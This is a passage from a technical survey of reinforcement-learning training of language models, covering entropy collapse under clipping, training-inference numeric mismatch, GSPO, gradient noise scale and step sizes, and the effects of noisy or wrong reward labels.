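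*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for simplified policies in which one token holds most of the probability. This assumption is reasonable for language models. At the start of one training run, a single token had at least 70% of the probability at 88% of positions, and at least 99% at 63% of positions. Clipping had no such effect in a model with random weights, whose token probabilities are close to uniform.

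Park and colleagues' most relevant test for noisy training used random rewards, which carry no information about quality. The updates should cancel out, but with clipping at κ = 0.2 on both sides, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Clipping had biased the updates towards lower entropy. To check that clipping was responsible, they also copied a model after one ordinary update and changed only the clipping in the next update. Clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, while clipping at the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006.

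Several teams have found that raising the upper limit is an effective remedy. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems steadily lost entropy with an upper limit of 1.2. With a limit of 1.28, entropy rose and test accuracy improved substantially. Jin and colleagues also found that a limit of 1.28 prevented the fall in entropy. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit on a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, averaged over three runs and four benchmarks, while average accuracy barely changed (38.0% against 38.2%).

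Removing the limit may make training somewhat less stable. On one of the four benchmarks, MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three runs grew from 2 points to 11. Jin and colleagues removed clipping entirely and saw no instability, but they attribute this to making few updates per batch. That may also explain why their result differs from that of Liu, Meng and colleagues, whose GRPO run without clipping collapsed.

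Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that sampling alone can lower entropy, even without clipping. For example, if a policy has two equally likely responses, A and B, that both earn a reward of 1, and training uses a learning rate of 0.4 and no baseline, then sampling A raises A's probability to 0.55 and sampling B lowers it to 0.45. The average is still 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.688 either way. The next batch is sampled from the more lopsided policy, so nothing pulls the probability back to 0.5.

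Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way if entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. They also predicted and observed a fall in entropy when every response received a reward of −1, which is surprising because such a reward penalises the most common responses most often. In the two-response example, the concavity condition fails once either response has a probability above about 82%, and from there noise slightly raises average entropy. The argument is therefore more convincing for a policy that still spreads its probability across responses than for one that already puts most of it on a single response.

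A good baseline reduces this effect. In the example, a critic that correctly predicted a reward of 1 would make every advantage zero, so the policy would not move. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell more slowly with advantage estimation than without it. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy choose less likely tokens more often, seems to help less. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), earlier work found that a higher temperature delays the fall in entropy but does not prevent it.

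Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act only on tokens whose probability and advantage are both high. Clip-Cov drops some of those tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. They report average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model in *Recipe*, a documentation page for the widely used training library verl.

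Longer runs have been less encouraging. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed there. Responses ran to the maximum length, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every response was wrong, so there were few differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had tokens to act on. Verma also reports a run in which Clip-Cov helped at first but response length later collapsed.

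A model can have low entropy without collapsing, and maximising entropy would be a mistake. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, an algorithm called GTPO drove a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy close to zero early in training, yet the model still finished with 71.0% on MATH500. Jin and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between entropy and accuracy on a programming benchmark (−0.89), a moderate positive one on a set of competition problems (0.42), and weak ones on the other mathematics tests. They also showed that gains in accuracy don't always require a loss of entropy. When they added an entropy bonus only while entropy was below its starting level, accuracy on those competition problems ended higher than without the bonus.

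### Two programs, two probabilities

Developers usually generate the model's responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

The policy gradient is correct on average only if the responses come from the policy being trained. When the generating and training programs compute different probabilities, the responses come from the generating program's version of the policy, μ, while the update applies to the training program's version, π. Ratio clipping usually doesn't account for this difference, because common GRPO software has the training program recompute the old probabilities, so the ratio's numerator and denominator both come from that program.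 At the first step on a batch, the ratio is exactly 1, even for a token that π would almost never have produced.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that also caused trouble for Haque and colleagues. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in bfloat16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format, so FP16 is eight times as precise. But FP16 has a much narrower range, and gradients can become too small to represent. To prevent this, the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor.

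Small errors in token probabilities can compound over a response. If π gave each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than μ did, the whole response would be 145 times as likely under π as under μ. Real errors partly cancel, but Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch still grew with length in bfloat16, and that FP16 made it about 24 times smaller.

To see whether this affects stability, they built a test that a sound algorithm should pass. They selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so training should be able to bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. Each iteration used 64 problems, with eight responses per problem, and took four gradient steps. They ran the test in two training libraries, verl and Oat.

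| Method | Number format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bfloat16 | Collapsed after peaking at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat |
| GRPO with a token-level correction | bfloat16 | Collapsed after peaking at 82% and 88% |
| GRPO with a whole-response correction | bfloat16 | Stable but slow; reached 95% |
| Policy gradient with a whole-response correction | FP16 | Stable; reached 99% |

Both corrections use importance sampling, which multiplies each gradient by π/μ to correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. The token-level version applies a capped ratio to each token. This reduces the error but leaves some bias, because it doesn't account for how earlier tokens changed the probability of reaching the current position. The whole-response version uses the ratio for the complete response and discards responses whose ratio exceeds 3. This removes most of the bias but has high variance, which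 explains the slow progress. Both also require an extra step that Qi and colleagues estimate adds 25% to the computation needed for training.

With FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically, which suggests that much of the earlier difference between them came from how well they tolerated rounding errors. FP16 also helped in larger models and with LoRA, where a bfloat16 run collapsed after about 600 steps. Training in bfloat16 but generating responses with 32-bit numbers was also stable, though generation was nearly three times slower. These results are good evidence that the mismatch causes collapse, because the team changed the precision but not the algorithm.

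In the runs that failed, the mismatch grew before the collapse, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them a probability near 0. Qi and colleagues don't have a confirmed explanation for this. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a vicious cycle. According to Li and Liu (2025), the mismatch can do harm through bias, which pushes the policy towards the wrong solution, or through variance, which stops learning.

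A few tokens may cause a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes training a multimodal model, found that collapse often began with one or a few tokens to which the generating program gave a probability above 0.4 and the training program a probability as low as 0.01. For the other tokens in the same response, the difference was about 0.001. Some whole-response corrections failed in this situation, so *LongCat-Next* directly limited the difference in probability for each token.

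Other recent corrections also work token by token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several of them and argues that a fixed limit on the ratio fails to account for how confident the model is about the token. It proposes a limit that tightens as confidence rises. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that corrections sometimes lengthened the stable period without preventing collapse, and proposes lowering the learning rate during training instead. In systems that keep generating responses while the model updates, outdated weights can amplify the mismatch, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

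### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, think using token-level ratios is a mistake. Importance sampling averages over many samples from the old distribution, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. In their view, the ratio therefore doesn't correct for the difference between the old and new policies, and it adds noise that builds up over long responses. They report collapses that they could not reverse by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning.

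Their alternative, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), gives every token in a response of length T the same ratio:

s = [ π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ]^(1/T)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the response. The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSPO clips it once for the whole response. Suppose one token in a 500-token response has a ratio of 5 and all the others have a ratio of 1. If the advantage were negative, GRPO would give that token a weight of 5, while s in GSPO would be only 1.003. GSPO still sets no upper limit on s when the advantage is negative, but a single token like this one barely changes it.

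Because s changes so little, its clipping range must be very narrow. Zheng, Liu and colleagues clipped s to between 0.9997 and 1.0004 for GSPO, and the token ratios to between 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. Clipping removed about a hundred times as many tokens from the update in GSPO as in GRPO, but GSPO still learned faster on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its sub-networks (the experts). After each update, about 10% of the experts selected for the same response changed, which made token ratios swing sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the team stored the original selection and reused it, which took extra memory and communication. GSPO did not need this step.

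It is less clear that the new ratio causes the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type with GSPO, then again with the ratio removed as a weight but the clipping kept. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected because the clipping range is so narrow that any response with a positive advantage that still contributes has a weight of almost exactly 1. GSPO probably helps mainly by discarding whole responses that have drifted too far and by weighting the remaining tokens equally. However, as *HISPO* (2026) points out, GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit and can't distinguish its parts.

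GSPO also tolerates some mismatch without correcting for it. In Qi and colleagues' bfloat16 test, GSPO stayed stable longer than GRPO with the token-level correction, but its gradient became undefined after 1,200 steps in verl.

### Which failures need noise to start

Entropy can fall even with an exact gradient and perfect rewards, because training moves probability towards the best response, and without a KL penalty nothing stops this before the policy puts all its probability on that response. Noise can speed up the fall, as the random-reward experiments show. The mismatch doesn't depend on wrong rewards or unlucky samples either, because rounding puts an error in the gradient from the first step, which training can then enlarge.

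The missing upper limit in ratio clipping can amplify an instability but not start one. Every ratio is 1 at the first step on a batch, so the missing limit matters only after something else, such as a noisy gradient or too high a learning rate, has moved a ratio far from 1. The critic's feedback loop needs an initial prediction error to start, but every real critic has one, and noisy rewards or fast changes in the policy make it larger.

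Accurate rewards are not enough to keep a run stable. Most of the collapses described here happened with verifiable rewards, which contain far fewer errors than a reward model's scores.

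## How much gradient noise can one step absorb?

The progress from a step grows in proportion to the learning rate, while the harm from zero-mean gradient noise grows with the square of the learning rate. A small enough step therefore still makes progress on average under any finite amount of noise, but a learning rate that is safe with an exact gradient may be harmful with a noisy one.

### The expected gain of a noisy step

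Let J(θ) be the expected reward, g its true gradient and ĝ the estimate from one batch. Theoretical work usually writes the learning rate as η instead of α, so the update is θ ← θ + ηĝ. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d never changes the gradient by more than L·d. L then limits the curvature of J, and any move Δ satisfies

J(θ + Δ) − J(θ) ≥ g·Δ − (L/2)‖Δ‖²

The first term is the gain that the slope promises. The second is the most that curvature can take back.

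Now set Δ = ηĝ and average over possible batches. If the noise has mean zero, g·ĝ averages ‖g‖². The squared length of ĝ averages more than that, because random noise makes a vector longer on average. It averages ‖g‖² + V/B, where V is the variance of one sample's gradient, summed over all the weights, and B is the number of independent samples in the batch. So

expected gain ≥ η‖g‖² − (Lη²/2)(‖g‖² + V/B)

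*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves the same inequality for minimising a loss. The right-hand side is a parabola in η. It peaks at

η* = (1/L) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V/B)

and returns to zero at exactly 2η*. Beyond that point the inequality guarantees nothing, and if J really does curve downwards by L in every direction, the average step makes the policy worse.

Suppose J does curve that way, with L = 1 and ‖g‖² = 1. The table gives the expected gain without noise, with V/B = 9, and with a batch ten times as large.

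| η | No noise | V/B = 0.9 | V/B = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.263 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 | −4 |

With V/B = 9, the best learning rate is 0.1 and the break-even point is 0.2. A rate of 0.5 loses 0.75 per step, although it would gain 0.375 without noise. The larger batch, with ten times the data, moves the break-even point to about 1.05 and raises the best possible gain per step about fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.26.

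A particular step can fail to help even when the average gain is positive. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) uses a stricter standard for policy gradients, under which a step must improve the expected reward with a chosen high probability. This requires a minimum batch size. With smaller batches, no nonzero step meets the standard, presumably because the true gradient could point away from the estimate.

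### The gradient noise scale

Dividing the formula for η* through by ‖g‖² gives

η* = (1/L) / (1 + ν/B), with ν = V/‖g‖²

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call ν, which is measured in samples, the simple gradient noise scale. When the batch size equals ν, the best step and the best gain are both half what an exact gradient would allow. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch size is far below ν, but mostly wastes computation when it is far above.

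A trainer can't observe g directly but can work out ν from the average squared gradient length at two batch sizes. Suppose ‖g‖² = 1 and V/B = 9 at a batch size of 64, so V = 576. The squared gradient length would then average 577 for single samples and 10 for batches of 64. Solving from these two averages recovers ‖g‖² = 1 and V = 576, so the noise scale is 576. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) uses this method in language-model pretraining, with batches of 1 and 64, and averages over 4,096 batches to get a usable estimate.

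McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale ν predicts the largest useful batch size to within roughly a factor of ten, across tasks where that size ranged from tens of images to millions of video-game frames. One of the looser fits was for a PPO agent playing one-against-one Dota, where the noise scale averaged 300,000 frames and the largest useful batch was about 3 million. The noise scale tends to grow tenfold or more during training, because the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same. A learning rate that is safe at the start can therefore pass the break-even point later.

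Language models seem to train at batch sizes well below their noise scale. If noise makes up most of the gradient, the gradient's length should fall with batch size B as B^(−0.5). In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics with verifiable rewards and measured an exponent of −0.47 between 512 and 8,192 responses per update. They found the same exponent for PPO with a different model between 256 and 2,048 responses.

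The gradient's length declined more slowly at the largest batches. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 responses multiplied the GRPO gradient's length by 0.82, whereas pure noise would give 0.71. Under the formula for squared length, this implies a noise scale of roughly 30,000 responses, so with a batch of 1,024 the best step would be about a thirtieth of the noise-free one. The same calculation for PPO gives about 1,200, which is too low to fit the steep decline at smaller batches. These estimates are rough at best.

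Longer tasks have noisier gradients, because a single reward at the end multiplies the sum of the gradient terms for every action. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) shows that when the reward lies between 0 and 1, the upper bound on V grows in proportion to the number of actions. In two simulated control tasks, lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 actions raised GRPO's noise scale from 13 to 533 in one and from 144 to 4,032 in the other. The paper does not measure the noise scale in language models.

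Wei and colleagues also extend the noise scale to biased gradients such as those PPO gets from an imperfect critic. Their approximation for the average cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine for the estimator's average gradient and equals 1 if there is no bias. With c = 1 and ν/B = 9 the cosine is 0.32, so a typical update points about 72 degrees away from the true gradient. A larger batch raises the cosine towards c but never past it.

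A critic can therefore help at small batch sizes and hurt at large ones. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 64 samples, PPO's cosine is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.37. With 1,024 samples, GRPO's is higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for PPO. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. The best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant with batches of 1,024 and 4,096.

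### What a constant step leaves behind

Near an optimum the gradient shrinks, but the noise may not. For example, if J = −θ²/2 for a single weight θ, then L = 1 and J has its maximum of 0 at θ = 0. With the noise variance still 9, each update multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − η and adds noise with variance 9η². These effects balance when the average squared distance is 9η/(2 − η), and the average shortfall in J is half of that.

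The shortfall is about 0.24 with η = 0.1 and 0.023 with η = 0.01, so it is roughly proportional to the learning rate. But the smaller rate needs about 69 steps to halve the initial distance from the optimum, while the larger rate needs about 7. Decaying the learning rate gets some of both advantages, with fast progress early and a small shortfall at the end. A batch ten times as large also cuts the shortfall to a tenth at the same learning rate.

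*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* proves an upper limit, proportional to the step size η, on the error that gradient noise leaves when η is constant and the objective has a single, well-curved optimum. *Error Lower Bounds of Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that this error does occur, with the weights forming a "fuzzy error ball" around the optimum. Language models don't meet the curvature condition, so these results describe at most what happens near a good solution.

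Once a run with a constant step size has settled, its gains and losses cancel on average, which puts η at the break-even point. McCandlish and colleagues saw this in an image classifier and a small language model, where updates settled at about twice the length that would have reduced the loss most. Both models kept learning, probably because only the most sharply curved directions had reached a balance. In their experience, always taking the locally best step makes good progress for a few steps and very little afterwards.

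The residual error also depends on how much noise remains at the optimum. In an ideal RLHF run, sampling noise would disappear there. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.5, the KL penalty stops the policy when A has probability 0.88. At that point both responses score 0.72 after the penalty, so a perfect critic makes every advantage zero. Real critics make errors and some judges' scores vary between calls, so some noise remains. Privacy noise also remains, because the trainer adds it regardless of the gradient.

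Constant learning rates can also fail much earlier. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that constant rates caused immediate collapse in training with verifiable rewards at a batch size of 64, and that warm-up followed by cosine decay prevented it. Residual error near an optimum can't explain a collapse that early. The first steps were more likely past the break-even point, in which case the warm-up mattered more than the decay.

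### What Adam changes

Language-model trainers normally use Adam, or its variant AdamW, instead of plain gradient ascent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by ηm/√v. If a weight's gradient has mean g and noise variance s², v settles near g² + s², and the average move is

ηg / √(g² + s²)

Under Adam, a weight with mean gradient g = 1 moves by η per step when there is no noise. When the noise has standard deviation s = 3, the average move falls to 0.32η, and at s = 30 it falls to 0.03η. Plain gradient ascent would move the weight by η on average in all three cases, plus a random movement proportional to s. Adam roughly limits the size of the whole step, so as the noise grows, less of the step goes in the useful direction. Heavy, steady noise under Adam is therefore more likely to slow learning than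 to make the weights explode.

Adam shortens its steps when gradients are noisy, but not enough to remove the need to tune the learning rate. In the worked example, where the noise variance is 9 times the squared gradient, the best plain step is a tenth of the noise-free step, but Adam shortens the useful movement only to 1/√10, or about a third. When noise dominates, the best plain step is proportional to the batch size B. Adam provides only a factor of √B, so the learning rate has to be scaled by the other √B. McCandlish and colleagues derive this square-root rule from the same approximation.

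Li and colleagues tested the rule on language models trained with GRPO. Runs that followed it learned about equally well from the same total number of responses, with anywhere from 512 to 8,192 responses per update. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses without raising the learning rate, training needed 67% more responses to reach the target score. The rule stopped working at 16,384 responses per update, near the batch size where the gradient's length stopped shrinking as it would if the gradient were pure noise.

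Adam also reacts slowly to a sudden change in noise. With common settings, v averages over roughly 1,000 steps and m over about 10. Suppose v has settled at 10 and one bad batch produces a gradient of 30. v rises only to 10.9, so that gradient moves the weight by about 9η in total over the following steps, or 29 times the usual average move. Gradient clipping limits this damage.

### Where the theory stops short for policy gradients

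The inequality applies to a policy-gradient step on fresh data, as long as L is finite, because J(θ) accounts for the change in the policy's responses. We can conclude little from it about a whole run, because once the policy changes, the next batch comes from a different distribution, with its own g, V and curvature. If the trainer takes several steps on one batch, the gradients after the first step are biased estimates of g.

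A step can also damage later training while barely changing the expected reward, J. Suppose responses A and B both deserve a reward of 1, and an update moves A's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. J doesn't change, so the inequality shows no harm. But B now appears in only 1% of samples, and if a later prompt requires a response like B, the policy will rarely sample it.

The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how much the policy changes. If one policy gives action A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and another uses 100θ in place of θ, both give A a probability of 0.5 at θ = 0. Increasing θ by 0.01 raises this to 0.5025 in the first policy and 0.73 in the second. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) therefore tracks two kinds of curvature. The Hessian describes how the slope of the expected reward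 changes. The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the policy is to its weights, and for a small step Δ the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½ΔᵀFΔ.

Computing either matrix for a whole language model is infeasible, so Melo and colleagues approximate both using only the last layer. Their algorithm, CAPO, predicts which tokens would abruptly change the objective or the policy and leaves them out of the update. On mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, GRPO collapsed at a higher learning rate and smaller batch size than usual. CAPO remained stable at these settings while dropping fewer than 8% of tokens, and it needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO did at its usual, more conservative settings. This suggests that a small share of tokens causes much of the instability.

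In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2025) derive a step-size limit that depends on the policy's sensitivity. An update of length η changes the log-odds of a correct answer by η times the update's alignment with the direction of improvement, with an error of at most (L_o + 8G²)η². Here G bounds how strongly a change in the weights can affect a response's log-probability, and L_o bounds how fast that effect changes. The safe step is shorter for a more sensitive policy, and they find in a token-level analysis that it also shrinks as responses get longer.

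In one problem constructed without noise, every update points towards improvement, but a constant step that is too long lowers the success rate with each update until it approaches zero. This shows that even an exact gradient has a maximum safe step, and noise lowers that maximum.

### Noise that accumulates over a long run

Steps that are individually safe can still do cumulative harm if nothing reverses their random effects. The entropy theorem by Huang and colleagues describes one such case. Its sampled gradients average zero, so the expected change in entropy has no term proportional to η. When the theorem's concavity condition holds, expected entropy still falls by an amount proportional to η²V/B.

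If V and the curvature stay about the same, the loss from gradient noise over K steps is proportional to Kη²V/B. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps would halve this loss without changing Kη, a rough measure of how much the policy can learn. Doubling the batch size would have the same effect.

Huang and colleagues focus mainly on how this affects the variety of correct answers. They treat the policy's distribution over correct responses as the target of training. An ideal update with right-or-wrong rewards raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so this target stays the same. Noise can change it, and the next update then starts from the altered target. In the example below, A and B are correct and C is wrong.

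| Policy | A | B | C | Share of A among correct responses | KL from the reference model | Conditional KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| After ideal training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| After noisy training | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% | 0.44 | 0.13 |

An ordinary KL penalty discourages even ideal training, because it also penalizes the policy for getting more answers right. Huang and colleagues instead propose a penalty on the conditional KL, which compares only the distributions over correct responses. To estimate it, they take the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model for each correct response in a group and subtract the average over the group's correct responses. Responses with above-average log-ratios lose reward, and those with below-average log-ratios gain it. The penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers or to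 groups with fewer than two correct answers.

In these runs, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Total entropy therefore falls as accuracy improves, even if the policy loses none of its correct solutions.

The conditional KL penalty was tested on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with GRPO. With a weight of 1, it preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a weight of 0.3, and with consistently higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the data, the model trained without a KL penalty did better on problems like those in training but collapsed on much harder ones. The conditional penalty outperformed ordinary KL of similar strength across the test sets.

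The results support the penalty more strongly than they support the explanation. The theorem covers plain gradient steps with no reward signal, whereas in ordinary training the reward also changes the policy. The main evidence linking the theorem to ordinary training is that runs with advantage estimation, which reduces variance, lost entropy more slowly while reaching similar training rewards. The models were small, and the listed settings include only one random seed. The penalty also needs a clear division between right and wrong answers, which a reward model's scores don't provide. Huang and colleagues outline an extension that rescales a bounded score into a probability of acceptance, but leave a detailed study to future work.

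## What happens when the rewards are wrong?

Smaller steps and larger batches can make up for random errors in the reward, but not for errors that favour particular responses. Most experiments with faulty rewards use verifiable rewards, where a researcher who knows the right answers can add errors at a chosen rate.

### Random errors shrink the gradient

Suppose a checker should give a response a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In practice it accepts a wrong response with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability b (the false-negative rate). A right response then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. If R is the true reward, one formula covers both cases:

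average observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) R

To get the expected policy gradient, multiply by ∇ log π(y | x) and average over the policy's responses:

expected gradient = a · average of [ ∇ log π ] + (1 − a − b) · average of [ R · ∇ log π ]

The first average is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The second is the true gradient g, so the errors turn g into (1 − a − b) g. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward corrections on the same relation. The relation holds only if all right responses have the same chance of rejection and all wrong responses have the same chance of acceptance.

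| a | b | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Factor on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 10% | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 60% | −0.2 |

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the average gradient keeps its direction and 70% of its length. In the earlier two-response example, where A is right and B is wrong, the average first step in θ falls from 0.1 to 0.07. When a + b = 1, the checker accepts right and wrong responses equally often, so the rewards contain no information about correctness. When a + b is greater than 1, the checker accepts wrong responses more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

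The errors also make the gradient noisier relative to its length. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, they barely change the variance of the observed reward (0.2475 instead of 0.25), but they reduce the squared length of the true signal to 49% of its original value. If the gradient's variance mostly follows the reward's, the noise scale about doubles, and the trainer needs roughly twice the batch size to get an equally well-aligned gradient.

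A checker with low average error rates can still reverse the gradient on some problems. Suppose a = b = 0.6 on a tenth of the problems and the checker makes no errors on the rest. Both rates average 6%, which gives a seemingly harmless factor of 0.88, but on that tenth the factor is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the gradient points the wrong way.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the errors change that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by

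(1 − a − b) / σ_r

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Normalisation can't change the sign, so the direction of learning still depends on whether a + b is below 1. It does change the speed. The formula gives these values for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2:

| Share of responses that are right | Advantage gap without errors | Advantage gap with errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
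| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.36 |

Random reward errors slow GRPO most on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. When only one response in a large group is wrong, the group's rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies the difference between that response and the rest. If errors also give many of the right responses a reward of 0, the wrong one no longer stands out.

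This matters late in training, when most responses are right. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the share of wrong responses after t steps eventually falls as 1/t² if the checker never rejects a right response, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. In the slower case, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes ten times as many steps, instead of about three times as many. False positives alone don't have this effect, as long as a is below 1.

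Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as a + b is below 1, errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. They tested this threshold by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, with artificial errors added to the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above. Each run made only two passes through the data, so the test supports the predicted change of direction better than the claim about where the policy ends up.

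In theory, the policy does not change systematically when a + b is exactly 1, but sampling noise still moves a real policy at random. Park and colleagues' experiment with random rewards also showed that ratio clipping can lower entropy.

### Wrong labels are not random errors

Maths checkers usually compare the policy's final answer with a stored label. If the label is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer each time the problem comes up, so the false-negative rate b is 1 on that problem. The false-positive rate a is the share of wrong responses that match the label. The gap in average reward between right and wrong responses is then 1 − a − b = −a.

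A wrong label does little direct harm if the policy never produces that answer. Every response gets a reward of 0, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and the trainer only wastes some computation. If the policy does produce the answer, the label reverses the training signal, and the reversal gets stronger as training makes the answer more common.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of wrong label. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 maths problems. In some runs they replaced correct labels with strings the model was unlikely to write, and in others with wrong answers the model had just written. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8.

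| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model is unlikely to produce | Labels the model has produced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model still gained 11 points when 90% of the labels were unreachable, which left only 80 usable problems, but it ended up worse than before training when 90% of the labels were replaced by its own wrong answers. The two columns are surprisingly close between 30% and 70%, and the first hardly changes after 50%, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring cells probably mean little.

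A model can improve even on problems with wrong labels because it uses the same weights for every problem. Yang and colleagues found that, with half the labels wrong, accuracy on the correctly and incorrectly labelled problems rose together early in training and diverged later. In their analysis, the correct answers keep gaining probability as long as the help from correctly labelled problems outweighs the effect of the wrong labels. If both kinds of label have equally strong effects and that help transfers in full, the break-even share of wrong labels is 50%. If only half of it transfers, the break-even share is a third. Tolerance of wrong labels should therefore depend on the model and the subject as well as on the error rate.

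### How much error can training tolerate?

Some papers from 2025 reported that language models could learn from extremely poor rewards. *Spurious Rewards*, for example, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data in which every label was supposedly wrong, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what it reached with clean labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels were the right answer in a different format.

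Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second language-model judge to remove correct labels from the whole dataset. This excluded 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100. After three passes through the remaining wrong labels, the model scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, 10.0% lower on AIME problems and 8.5% lower on another set of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

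The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 database-query problems from BIRD, a widely used training set, and found human annotation errors in 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original 600 problems than after training on the corrected versions. This is some of the most relevant evidence for practice because the errors were already in the dataset, not added for the experiment.

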